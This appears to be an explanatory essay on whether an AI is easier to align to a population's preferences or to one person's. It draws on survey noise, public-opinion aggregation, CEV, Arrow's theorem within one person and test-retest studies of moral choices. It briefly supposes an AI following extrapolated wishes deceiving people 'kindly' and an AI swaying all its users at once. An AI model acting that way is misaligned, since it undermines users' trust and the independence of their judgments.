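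| Independent answers from the user | Error of their average | Error of the best blend | Weight on the user's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.147 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.103 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 99% |

Knowing the crowd average helps as much as about 1.3 extra answers from the user (0.34/0.26), which is a lot for a new user but very little for one who has already answered ten times.

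The crowd average is a better guide to a person's view than one of their own answers when occasion noise is larger than the personal component. In Leder and colleagues' data it was smaller, both for faces and for abstract art, so one rating from the person would have been the better guide. The figure of 0.26 is also an average across users. If someone's stable view of a reply is one standard deviation from the general view, predicting it from the crowd gives a squared error of 1, however large the crowd is. For that user, even one noisy answer is usually a better guide.

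### Errors that everyone shares

All these calculations assume that people's errors are independent. Suppose instead that something pushes everybody's rating of a given reply in the same direction, such as a habit of rewarding length. If the size of this push varies between replies with a variance of 0.05, the error for the population average becomes

0.05 + 0.60 / n

With 100 people the error is 0.056, and with a million it is still 0.05.

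The individual makes the shared error too, so it doesn't make the individual easier to learn about. One answer from one person now has an error of 0.39, about seven times the crowd's error instead of 57 times. With 100 answers each, the two errors are almost equal, at 0.053 for the person and 0.056 for the crowd. The population's advantage depends on how much of the error is independent. It would shrink if the order of the replies swayed most raters the same way, or if one widely used AI influenced all its users at once.

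### The dispute over public opinion

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether unreliable individual answers can add up to a reliable collective one. In 1964, Philip Converse reported on interviews that asked the same American voters the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. Answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power almost perfectly fitted a model in which fewer than a fifth of people held a fixed view and everyone else guessed. People who had raised an issue unprompted were much more consistent about it.

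The first interview predicted people's answers in the third about as well as the second interview did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the second would have predicted them better. The three-part model predicts the same pattern, because the stable part of a person's view doesn't change and the noise is new each time. So we can't tell from the pattern alone whether some people had no opinion or most people had one and reported it badly.

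Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, found far more stability in the public as a whole. They collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of these, the share of people giving each answer never changed by as much as six percentage points, roughly the amount needed to rule out sampling error. Pollsters had asked 173 of the questions often enough to reveal repeated swings back and forth, but only 31 of those showed such swings. Page and Shapiro suggest that random errors and temporary changes of mind cancel out across respondents. They developed the argument further in their book *The Rational Public* (1992).

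Page and Shapiro argue that collective opinion is meaningful as well as stable. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, every question would split about evenly, but some questions produced lopsided majorities. Opinion also changed in ways that made sense. For instance, support for spending on the space program fell during recessions. This shows that the results reflect some people's views, though not necessarily most people's. Suppose 80% of people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, while 15% firmly say yes and 5% firmly say no. Every large survey will find about 55% in favor, a stable result that reflects the views of only a fifth of the public.

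Page and Shapiro also appeal to a theorem by Condorcet. If each member of a group judges independently and is right slightly more often than not, the majority is right even more often. When each person is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if something misleads people so that each is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is almost always wrong.

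Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, argues that real voters' errors are not independent enough for this to work. His evidence comes from his 1996 study of six US presidential elections, from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how people would have voted if fully informed from the choices of well-informed voters who were otherwise similar. An individual's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed from the informed estimate by about ten percentage points on average. For the electorate as a whole, the average gap was three points. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

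These results partly support both sides. Aggregation removed most of the individual error, so the electorate came closer to its informed choice than the typical voter did. But if the errors had been independent, averaging over a hundred million voters would have reduced a ten-point error to about a thousandth of a point. Nearly all of the remaining three points must come from errors that voters share.

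Some shared errors are short-lived. Bartels describes a Texas election campaign in which heavy television advertising raised support for a candidate by seven points the next day but had no detectable effect two days after the ads ran. This behaves like occasion noise that affects a whole population at once. Surveying more people the day after the ads would not have removed this error, but surveying them again later in the week would have.

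Other shared errors last for years. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan reports that 47% of the American public thought "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists thought it wasn't a reason at all. The difference between the two groups' economic beliefs shrank only slightly when Caplan allowed for income, job security, sex and race. In *Majorities Against Utility* (2008), he concludes that voters' errors tend to compound instead of canceling. The weakness of this argument is that Caplan has to assume economists are usually right when they disagree with the public. He grants that experts have been wrong before, but thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who sides against them.

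Althaus finds in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* that surveys can reflect some groups' views more than others' because some groups know more about politics. Suppose half of an assistant's users prefer blunt replies and pick them 90% of the time, while the other half prefer gentle replies but, being new to such comparisons, pick them only 60% of the time. The blunt reply gets 65% of the choices from this evenly divided population, because the newcomers' errors cancel out many of the choices that match their preference and so reduce their influence.

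*Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* describes a skeptical reply to Althaus by the political scientist Robert Erikson, who noted that the simulated informed public wanted fewer government services but also supported taxation more. Such estimates of what an informed public would want assume that poorly informed people who learned more would come to agree with well-informed people who resemble them. They might not agree if the same interests that led some people to study politics also shaped their opinions.

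Whether a misinformed preference counts as an error depends on what the developer is aligning the AI to. If the target is what people want now, a preference based on a false belief is part of the target, and the critics' findings are mostly irrelevant. If the target is what people would want if they knew the facts, the errors Bartels and Caplan describe affect both the individual and the population, and more data of the same kind won't remove them.

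### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) takes the second kind of target much further. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the starting goal for a superintelligent AI. He begins with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, so a helper should work out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this to what people would want if they also thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together".

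Extrapolation can fail even for one person. Yudkowsky calls a person's extrapolated wishes *spread* if they could turn out in many different ways, and *muddled* if they contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. With a whole population, the AI can look for *coherence*, meaning strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes with no strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. In Yudkowsky's original scheme, the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would stop or call a programmer.

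Yudkowsky gives a reason why a population could be easier to predict than one person. To predict one person's choices exactly, an AI might have to simulate that person in such detail that the simulation would itself be a person, which would be wrong to create and discard. A ban on such simulations could limit what the AI can know about any individual. The AI might still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition, without knowing which side a particular person would take. Similarly, pollsters can predict a vote share more accurately than one voter's choice.

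However, this makes the population easier to forecast but doesn't settle what to do for a minority who disagree. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of humanity were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, and he declines to prohibit this in advance. He thinks a programmer who wrote in a list of rights would be making a decision that belongs to humanity, and would probably get some of the rights wrong. As a safeguard, he proposes a person who could look at the predicted outcome and use an off switch to reject it.

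Yudkowsky's main reason for starting with humanity as a whole is that this choice can be revised later, not that a population is easier to predict. Humanity could collectively decide to let everyone have an AI of their own. But if the AI starts by serving individuals separately, the programmers have to set the rules for how those individuals interact, and he thinks nobody could then change them. Even deciding who counts as an individual would be difficult, since an infant's wishes may not include growing up.

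CEV makes alignment easier partly because it requires less of the AI, which acts only where people agree. A developer could also let a one-person AI hold back whenever its user's extrapolated wishes are spread or muddled. A population adds a further check, because agreement among people with different quirks is unlikely to result from any one quirk. But the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes by the same method, so a flaw in the method would affect everyone's results, and agreement would not expose it. Yudkowsky himself worries that avoiding detailed simulations could introduce "systematic biases".

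People's extrapolated wishes may also agree on too little. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) lists this as one of the proposal's two main problems, the other being the great difficulty of building such a system. It adds that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims for a changing mixture of people pursuing different goals, and doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that CEV treats even deep disagreements about values as mistakes that better reasoning would clear up. If some disagreements are not mistakes, they are closer to the personal component of a rating than to noise. Averaging would still remove them, but the developer would need a reason to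 want that.

### Learning public norms

A population may be easier to serve than one person because its norms are public. People teach norms to children, write them into laws and professional codes, and object when somebody breaks them. A private preference leaves much less evidence. An assistant may have to ask a user whether they would enjoy harsh criticism, but almost any experienced writing teacher could explain how to criticize a beginner's work without being cruel.

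When a developer asks people what they like, their answers differ partly because their tastes do. If the developer instead asks what their community considers acceptable, they are all describing the same thing, so any differences between their answers are errors to average out, unless the community itself is divided. One knowledgeable person can also answer for others about what the community accepts, whereas a stranger can't answer for a user's private taste.

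But norms settle only some questions. If a community accepts both blunt and gentle replies, the assistant still has to find out which the user prefers. People can also share a false belief about what their neighbors would tolerate, and a norm that everyone can describe may still be unjust to some of the people it governs.

A worldwide population also has no single set of norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal AI should help discover. It argues that people instead have their own culture's "thick and particularistic morality", meaning detailed rules and ideals that belong to a particular way of life. If that is right, norms may be easy to learn within one community, but an assistant that serves many communities has to work out which norms apply to each conversation and what to do when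 they conflict.

*Position* (2026) proposes a smaller common core that would avoid much of this difficulty. It argues that almost any set of goals depends on accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, so a developer can require these of an AI without first working out what humanity ultimately wants. Developers can already check accuracy and competence against the outside world. An AI following CEV would deceive people if extrapolated humanity approved of some kindly deception, while an AI bound by this core would not. But these requirements would be just as useful in an assistant for one person, so they make part of the task easier for both targets. They also don't settle how bluntly an honest and competent assistant should tell a writer that the ending fails.

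## The case that one person poses the same problem as a group

A writer may want blunt comments because they improve the story, and gentle comments because they make it easier to keep writing. An assistant that serves only this writer still needs a way to combine the two aims. According to the third view, a developer faces the same problem with a population. One person has competing criteria, passing moods and different values at different times of life, so aligning an AI to one person also requires aggregation.

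### A vote among criteria

Suppose someone has job offers from a bank, a laboratory and a school, and cares about pay, interest and time with family.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Bank | Laboratory | School |
| Interest | Laboratory | School | Bank |
| Family time | School | Bank | Laboratory |

Suppose a person is choosing between jobs at a bank, a laboratory and a school, and cares about pay, interesting work and family time. The bank is better than the laboratory on pay and family time, the laboratory is better than the school on pay and interesting work, and the school is better than the bank on interesting work and family time. If the person prefers whichever of two jobs is better on more criteria, their preferences form a cycle, as a family's votes can when its members disagree. Whichever job an assistant recommends, another is better on two of the three criteria.

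The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker in a 1986 chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. In this kind of argument, criteria take the place of voters, so the condition against dictators means that no single criterion may always decide. If a person ranks three or more jobs by pay, interest and family time, no rule for combining those rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions.

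*Faustian Agents* (Vienneau, 2010) concludes that a person who judges by several criteria with no common measure will generally lack a single overall ranking. Krause later used "character" for a person's method of choosing when the rankings by different criteria conflict. On this account, two people could agree about every job's pay, hours and how interesting it is, and still choose different jobs.

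Cycles can arise even when every ranking is sensible. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem stretching to other fields*, gives an engineering example with four designs, A to D, in order of increasing power. By weight, the order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. By power relative to weight it is C, B, D, A, and by cost it is D, A, B, C. Two of the three criteria favor A over B, two favor B over D, and two favor D over A.

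One person can settle conflicts between criteria in ways that would be unfair in a group. A job-seeker who always takes the best-paid job wrongs nobody, though the choice may be unwise. Voters usually have equal votes, but Maarten Franssen, whose work on engineering design Gaertner reviews, observes that criteria would rarely be equally important. A person may also be able to say how much better one job is than another, for example by scoring each offer out of 10.

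| | Pay | Interest | Family time | Average, equal weights | Average, pay counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Laboratory | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| School | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

The scores remove the cycle, but which job wins now depends on the weights. The school wins if the criteria count equally, and the laboratory wins if pay counts for 50%, interest for 30% and family time for 20%. As in Harsanyi's theorem, somebody has to set the weights, but here the job-seeker has an undisputed right to do it.

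But the job-seeker may not know the weights, or may be unable to compare an hour with the children to any amount of pay. Gaertner describes a similar dispute about how scientists choose between theories. Samir Okasha proposes to escape Arrow's theorem by using more information than rankings contain. Jacob Stegenga replies that scientists often have only rankings, with no common scale for virtues such as simplicity and accuracy.

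Even if one person poses the same kind of problem as a group, a developer serving a population has to deal with conflicts within people as well as between them. List's *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* extends Arrow's framework to groups in which each member has several rankings, one for each dimension of the choice. An impossibility theorem still holds, and there is now a danger that one dimension will dominate, as well as the danger that one person will.

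### Several rankings behind one person's choices

Suppose the job-seeker would choose the laboratory if only the laboratory and the school made offers, but would choose the school if the bank made an offer too. No single ranking can produce both choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, explain such behavior with a collection of rankings, where every choice must be the best available option according to at least one of them. Here two rankings are enough, one with the laboratory first and one with the school first.

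Kalai and colleagues also work out how many rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices. One ranking per option is enough if each option comes first in its own ranking, because every possible choice is then the best one according to some ranking. But a developer who assumes this many rankings can't use them to predict what the person will choose, since they are consistent with any choice. The account is informative only if a few rankings cover many choices and the developer can tell which ranking applies when.

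Repetition helps with the second task. If the bank's offer reminds the job-seeker how much family time matters, the switch to the school should happen again in similar situations. If the job-seeker misread an offer, it probably won't. But the job-seeker could also switch every time because of the same mistake.

### Telling preferences from errors

More observation can't settle whether a regular pattern in a person's behavior is a preference or a mistake, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* is how much the person values each action in each situation. The *planner* turns these values into behavior, so it includes all the person's skill, bias and error. They then suppose that an AI knows exactly what the person would do in every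 situation, and ask whether it could work out the reward function.

It could not. If a writer always picks the gentle reply, at least three explanations fit:

- The writer wants gentle replies and chooses perfectly.
- The writer wants blunt replies and makes the worst choice every time.
- The writer doesn't care and picks gentle replies anyway.

All three explanations predict the same behavior, so observing more of the writer's choices can't show which is correct. In general, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the behavior the AI observed. An AI that acts on its best guess could therefore serve the person's real preferences very badly.

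Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first explanation to the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the first explanation into the second takes little more than two minus signs, one on the values and one on the planner, so the two are almost equally simple. The same change can be made to any explanation, including the true one.

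A preference for simple explanations also favors ones that are too crude. An AI can describe anyone as a perfect chooser by assigning a value of 1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else. That takes barely more code than describing the behavior itself. A realistic explanation has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes the realistic explanation longer.

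A hand of poker illustrates the problem. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means that he has them. Either aim would explain the call, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

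Observing Alice's thinking as she decides could help reveal what she wants. If she estimated her chances from the cards, she probably wants the money, and if she estimated them from Bob's manner, she probably wants him to win. But this works only if the observer correctly interprets what is going on in her head. That requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which goals are plausible or what counts as reasonable behavior. These can't be learned from observation alone. People make them constantly, as when someone sees a friend running after a departing train and assumes the friend wanted to catch it rather than miss it.

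Developers who use the Bradley-Terry model assume that people's errors are random. This rules out the writer who always picks the worse reply. It also makes every systematic error look like a preference, so a developer who suspects a particular bias has to add it to the model. Researchers have done this for people who give too much weight to the near future, estimating the bias and the preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that a few modest assumptions, combined with enough data, could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty about which choices are errors and which reflect preferences.

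Data from more people doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. If each person's behavior fits both a set of preferences and its opposite, the combined records of a million people also fit both. However, more people can make an assumption more useful. Suppose a developer shows the blunt reply first to half the users and the gentle reply first to the other half, and each half leans toward whichever reply came first. If the developer assumes that the two halves have the same preferences on average and that nobody cares about the order, the difference between their choices measures the bias toward the first reply. This is harder with one user, who can see a given pair for the first time only once. A similar experiment could show that people choose flattering replies more often, but not whether they want flattery or are misled by it.

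A developer could also ask many people which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree when they judge each other irrational, which suggests that they share normative assumptions. But American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and in another study some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A developer who relies on such judgments will have to combine many people's opinions about what counts as an error, even to build an AI for one person.

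### Past, present and future selves

The conflicts so far have been between things a person wants at one time, but values also change over the years. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now values directing her own work slightly less than conformity, but enough that police work would frustrate her. She knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and would then like police work slightly better than she would now like conservation.

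Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group and combines their utilities in a weighted average. Suppose Aneri now rates conservation 8 out of 10 and police work 3. Her later self would rate police work 8.5 if she joined the police, and would still rate conservation 8 if she chose that instead. If her present and later selves get equal weight, police work scores 5.75 and conservation 8. Police work scores higher only if her present self gets less than about 9% of the weight.

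Pettigrew rejects giving all the weight to either the present self or the later one. If only the present self counts, Aneri can never choose to outgrow her current values, and if only the later self counts, she should adopt any values that are slightly easier to satisfy. Rejecting both options applies Arrow's condition against dictators to the selves within one life. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew's short statement of the same view, describes the present self as holding decision-making power for the whole collective of selves until the next self takes over.

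An assistant that learns from Aneri's answers therefore learns only from her present self. A developer can survey a neglected part of a population, but nobody can survey Aneri as she will be in ten years. Her choice also determines which later self will exist. In an ordinary vote, the group has the same members whichever option wins, so adding two points to every score from one member doesn't change the result. But Aneri the police officer will exist only if Aneri chooses police work, so adding two points to that self's scale would raise the score of police work alone. Pettigrew concludes that a person choosing between possible selves has to know where each self's scale starts, as well as how large its units are.

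The theory also leaves the weights largely open. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that they need only add up to 1. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once retired he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves that are psychologically closer to the present one, which favors charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Burri concludes that the theory offers only limited practical guidance, though she doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

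### What one person can do and a group cannot

A person who has changed can compare how strongly her past and present selves feel. Pettigrew suggests that Aneri could judge how much her liking for police work has grown by matching the increase to a difference she remembers, such as how much more she used to enjoy one outcome than another. Two such matches are enough to put both selves on one scale. Strangers have no shared memory, so comparing strength of feeling, the problem that troubled Arrow, is easier within one life. But the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can accurately imagine being a parent before they become one. If Paul is right, the comparison may become possible only after the decision.

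Selves also have less opportunity to vote tactically, such as by ranking a favorite's strongest rival last. Pettigrew notes that a person combines their selves' true rankings, not the rankings they report. To vote this way, Aneri would have to make herself actually dislike the rival option.

Reflection is another advantage. *Fallible but improvable*, a study for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, tested whether people make more consistent moral judgments when they get a second chance. In its main experiment, 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Participants scored the two cases in a pair differently 62% of the time. They then judged the cases again under one of three conditions.

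| Second round | Inconsistencies fully resolved | Average reduction in inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 38% | 23% |
| Both cases on one screen | 52% | 38% |
| Both on one screen, after a prompt to check earlier answers for consistency | 51% | 48% |

Seeing the cases together clearly helped, but the further benefit of the prompt could be due to chance. Across all three conditions, participants fully resolved 46% of their inconsistencies and left 30% unchanged, including some they had openly recognized.

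A consistent pair of answers can still be wrong, and a participant who saw a real moral difference between two cases would count as inconsistent. Even so, the result suggests a method for an assistant that serves one person. If a writer has asked for blunt comments on one story and gentle comments on a similar one, the assistant can show the writer both requests together and ask which to follow. A group can reconsider too, but any member who remains unpersuaded still has a separate claim, whereas nobody is left to object once the writer decides.

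Reflection doesn't settle every conflict. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same, and she would regret not writing it. She can foresee both regrets, but thinking about them doesn't remove either.

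One person can accept a loss now for a gain later. Someone who works extra evenings to pay for a long holiday gets to enjoy the holiday. If an assistant improves its replies to most users by making them much worse for a few, those few get nothing in return. John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism extends to a whole society a way of choosing that suits one person. But this contrast weakens as a person changes. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety, by which time he probably won't enjoy it. The trip may never make up for the £50, even though the same person pays and goes.

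Thomas Cederborg, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, rejects the analogy more fundamentally. Cederborg argues that groups and individuals are different kinds of thing, so there is no reason to expect that doing what a group wants will be good for its members. Similarly, it isn't surprising that doing what a person wants can be bad for that person's cells.

This objection doesn't change the mathematics of aggregation, since the job-seeker's three criteria form a cycle whether or not criteria resemble people. It does affect how much harm a bad rule can do. A developer who gives too little weight to the job-seeker's interest in pay serves one person badly, and that person can correct the weight, whereas a minority given too little weight may have no power to correct it. Future selves fall somewhere in between. They will have to live with the result, as a minority does, but they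 can't object until the decision has been made.

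## How consistently one person answers the same question

In most studies that repeat questions after a few days or weeks, people give the same answer between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the time. That is well above chance, but a developer who asks only once can't tell which answers would have changed.

### Surveys, games and film ratings

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues asked 1,052 US adults 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion, and asked them again two weeks later. Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, and guessing at random 35%. A person's earlier answer therefore predicted their later one much better than the most common answer did.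 Some of the questions concern matters such as work, which rarely change in two weeks, so consistency on opinions alone is probably lower.

The same participants also played five economic games, such as dividing a sum with another player, for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, their second choice differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Using the sample average to predict everyone's choice gave an error of 0.28, so a person's own earlier choice was only a modestly better predictor. Personality scores were far more consistent, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two occasions. Each score combines answers to several questions, so much of the noise in the separate answers cancels out.

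In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans the same 88 questions twice, at least two weeks apart. The questions included choices between lotteries, which test attitudes to risk, and whether to buy each of 40 products at a given price. People's first and second answers agreed 81.7% on average across 17 tasks. This figure gives partial credit for near misses, so someone who answers 4 and then 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83% for that question. Because two random answers on such a scale would score 62% on average, 81.7% reflects less consistency than it seems to.

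One person's ratings of the same film also vary. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) examined this noise because recommender systems learn from such ratings. For *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), people rated the same film trailers in five trials and could not reproduce their own ratings. When the researchers used each trial's ratings to rank three recommender systems, the order changed from trial to trial, and one system could finish first or last.

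*Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* uses the term *magic barrier* for the lowest error that this noise allows any system to expect when predicting people's ratings. Even a system that knew a person's stable taste exactly could not predict the noise in their next rating. With the illustrative variances used earlier, the barrier would be 0.34, the full variance of the occasion noise.

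### Kidney choices over two weeks

Moral choices might be steadier than tastes, since people tend to expect reasons for a change of moral view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make repeated pairs harder to recognize.

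The analysis included only people who had given at least 300 answers, which left 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two. In Study Two, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and nearly everyone chose the same patient in each. The other three divided people. In one of these, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose Patient A 53% of the time.

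Boerstler and colleagues measured how often each participant made their usual choice. The average was about 99% on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% on the contested ones. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six. In Study One, the average was 90% to 95% on the contested pairs, but only one of those pairs really divided the participants.

The 86% average is the share of answers that matched a person's more common choice, which is higher than the chance that two of their answers match. Someone who makes their usual choice eight times out of ten gives matching answers on two random occasions only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Even someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on this measure. The published averages and the spread between participants allow an estimate of how often two answers to each contested pair would match.

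| Contested pair | Answers favoring the more popular patient | Participants' usual choice | Two answers from one person match | Two answers from different people match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 86% | about 79% | about 53% |
| Second | 53% | 86% | about 80% | about 50% |
| Third | 72% | 88% | about 82% | about 60% |

On the second pair, two strangers gave the same answer no more than half the time, while a person repeated their own earlier answer four times out of five. About 60% of the variation in answers to that pair therefore came from lasting differences between people, and about 40% came from occasion noise. A developer trying to predict whom a particular person would choose in this case would learn more from one answer by that person than from any number of answers by others.

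### What the models of different sessions show

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from each session. They used the models to predict choices for every possible pair of patients and counted how often the predictions for the same participant matched across sessions. For comparison, they fitted one model to all of each participant's sessions and compared different people. They also invented a participant who followed a fixed rule, such as preferring whoever had waited longer and considering dependents only to break a tie. Because this participant always follows the same rule, any disagreement between models of their sessions comes from the difficulty of learning a rule from 60 answers.

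| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Different sessions of one person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different sessions of the fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

In Study Two, models of the same person's different sessions agreed 9 points less often than models of the fixed rule, which suggests that people weighed the patients' details differently from day to day. The same-person models agreed only 6 points more often than models of different people. Boerstler and colleagues call this small gap surprising if we expect people to agree with themselves much more than with others. It suggests that a developer who models somebody from one session learns little about that person beyond what other people's answers would show.

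However, the comparison probably understates how distinctive people are. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, up to ten times as much data as the single-session models. More data makes a model less erratic, which raises agreement between models even if the people are no more alike. With one session each, the models of different people would probably have agreed less than 73.4% of the time. Many of the possible pairs are also too easy to reveal personal differences, because almost any sensible model gives the same answer for them. On the contested pairs, the gap between a person and a stranger was 22 to 30 points.

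The comparison with the fixed rule also doesn't isolate inconsistency perfectly. A person who weighs five considerations at once may be harder to learn than a rule that checks them in order, even if the person's answers never change. There were few participants, most were American, and they had nothing at stake. Of the 82 people recruited for Study Two, only 29 answered everything.

### Four types of participant

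A larger study of the same kind suggests that averages hide big differences between people. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analyzed the kidney choices of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, with six pairs repeated twice. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favored the same patient, and less consistent when the details were evenly balanced.

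Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median twice, once by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and once by how similar the models of their successive sessions were.

| Repeated answers | Models of sessions | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the details that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also simplified, starting from more complicated models |
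| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many details, with little change in the weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many details, and the weights shifted a lot |

Because the dividing lines are medians, the table doesn't show that 153 people were unstable by any absolute standard. But some types were easier for an AI model to predict than others. The researchers trained a small neural network for each participant on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. No model could eliminate all of that difference, because an inconsistent person's answers are noisy in the test data too.

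The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everybody's answers pooled together. It made more errors than the personal networks for all four types. The personal networks' advantage may not come from training on one person's answers, because the two kinds of model also differ in architecture and in how they learned from the data. A fair test would train the same kind of model once on one person's answers and once on everyone's.

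Only about a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. Those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, and a user who answers an assistant's questions in passing may be less consistent than either group.

### Wording and question format

These studies ask the same question in the same form each time, so they can miss errors that the form causes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position. If the experimenters had repeated the test with the same layout, many people might have made the same choice again and looked consistent, even though the pairs were identical.

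Question format can even reverse a moral judgment. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies, with 719 people in total, comparing killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants judged the direct killing worse when they rated each act on its own, but judged the indirect killing worse when they saw the acts side by side. The reversal occurred both when different people saw the two formats and when the same people saw both.

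Landy and colleagues found further reversals between rating, choosing and *matching*, a task in which people supply the value that would make two options equally good. They conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment. A person could be consistent within each format and still contradict themselves between formats. So even for a single user, a developer who collects ratings may end up with a different target from one who collects comparisons, and repeating the questions in either format would not reveal the problem.

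Changes in wording have smaller effects on some tasks. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten professional annotators worked from paraphrased versions of the same instructions. Their agreement was 0.80 and varied by 0.07 on kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators who judged how similar two replies were gave highly stable answers after a substantial delay, even with the replies in reverse order. But they often disagreed with one another about similarity of meaning, with agreement of only 0.33 on a comparable scale. People can therefore have steady personal standards even for a judgment that sounds almost factual.

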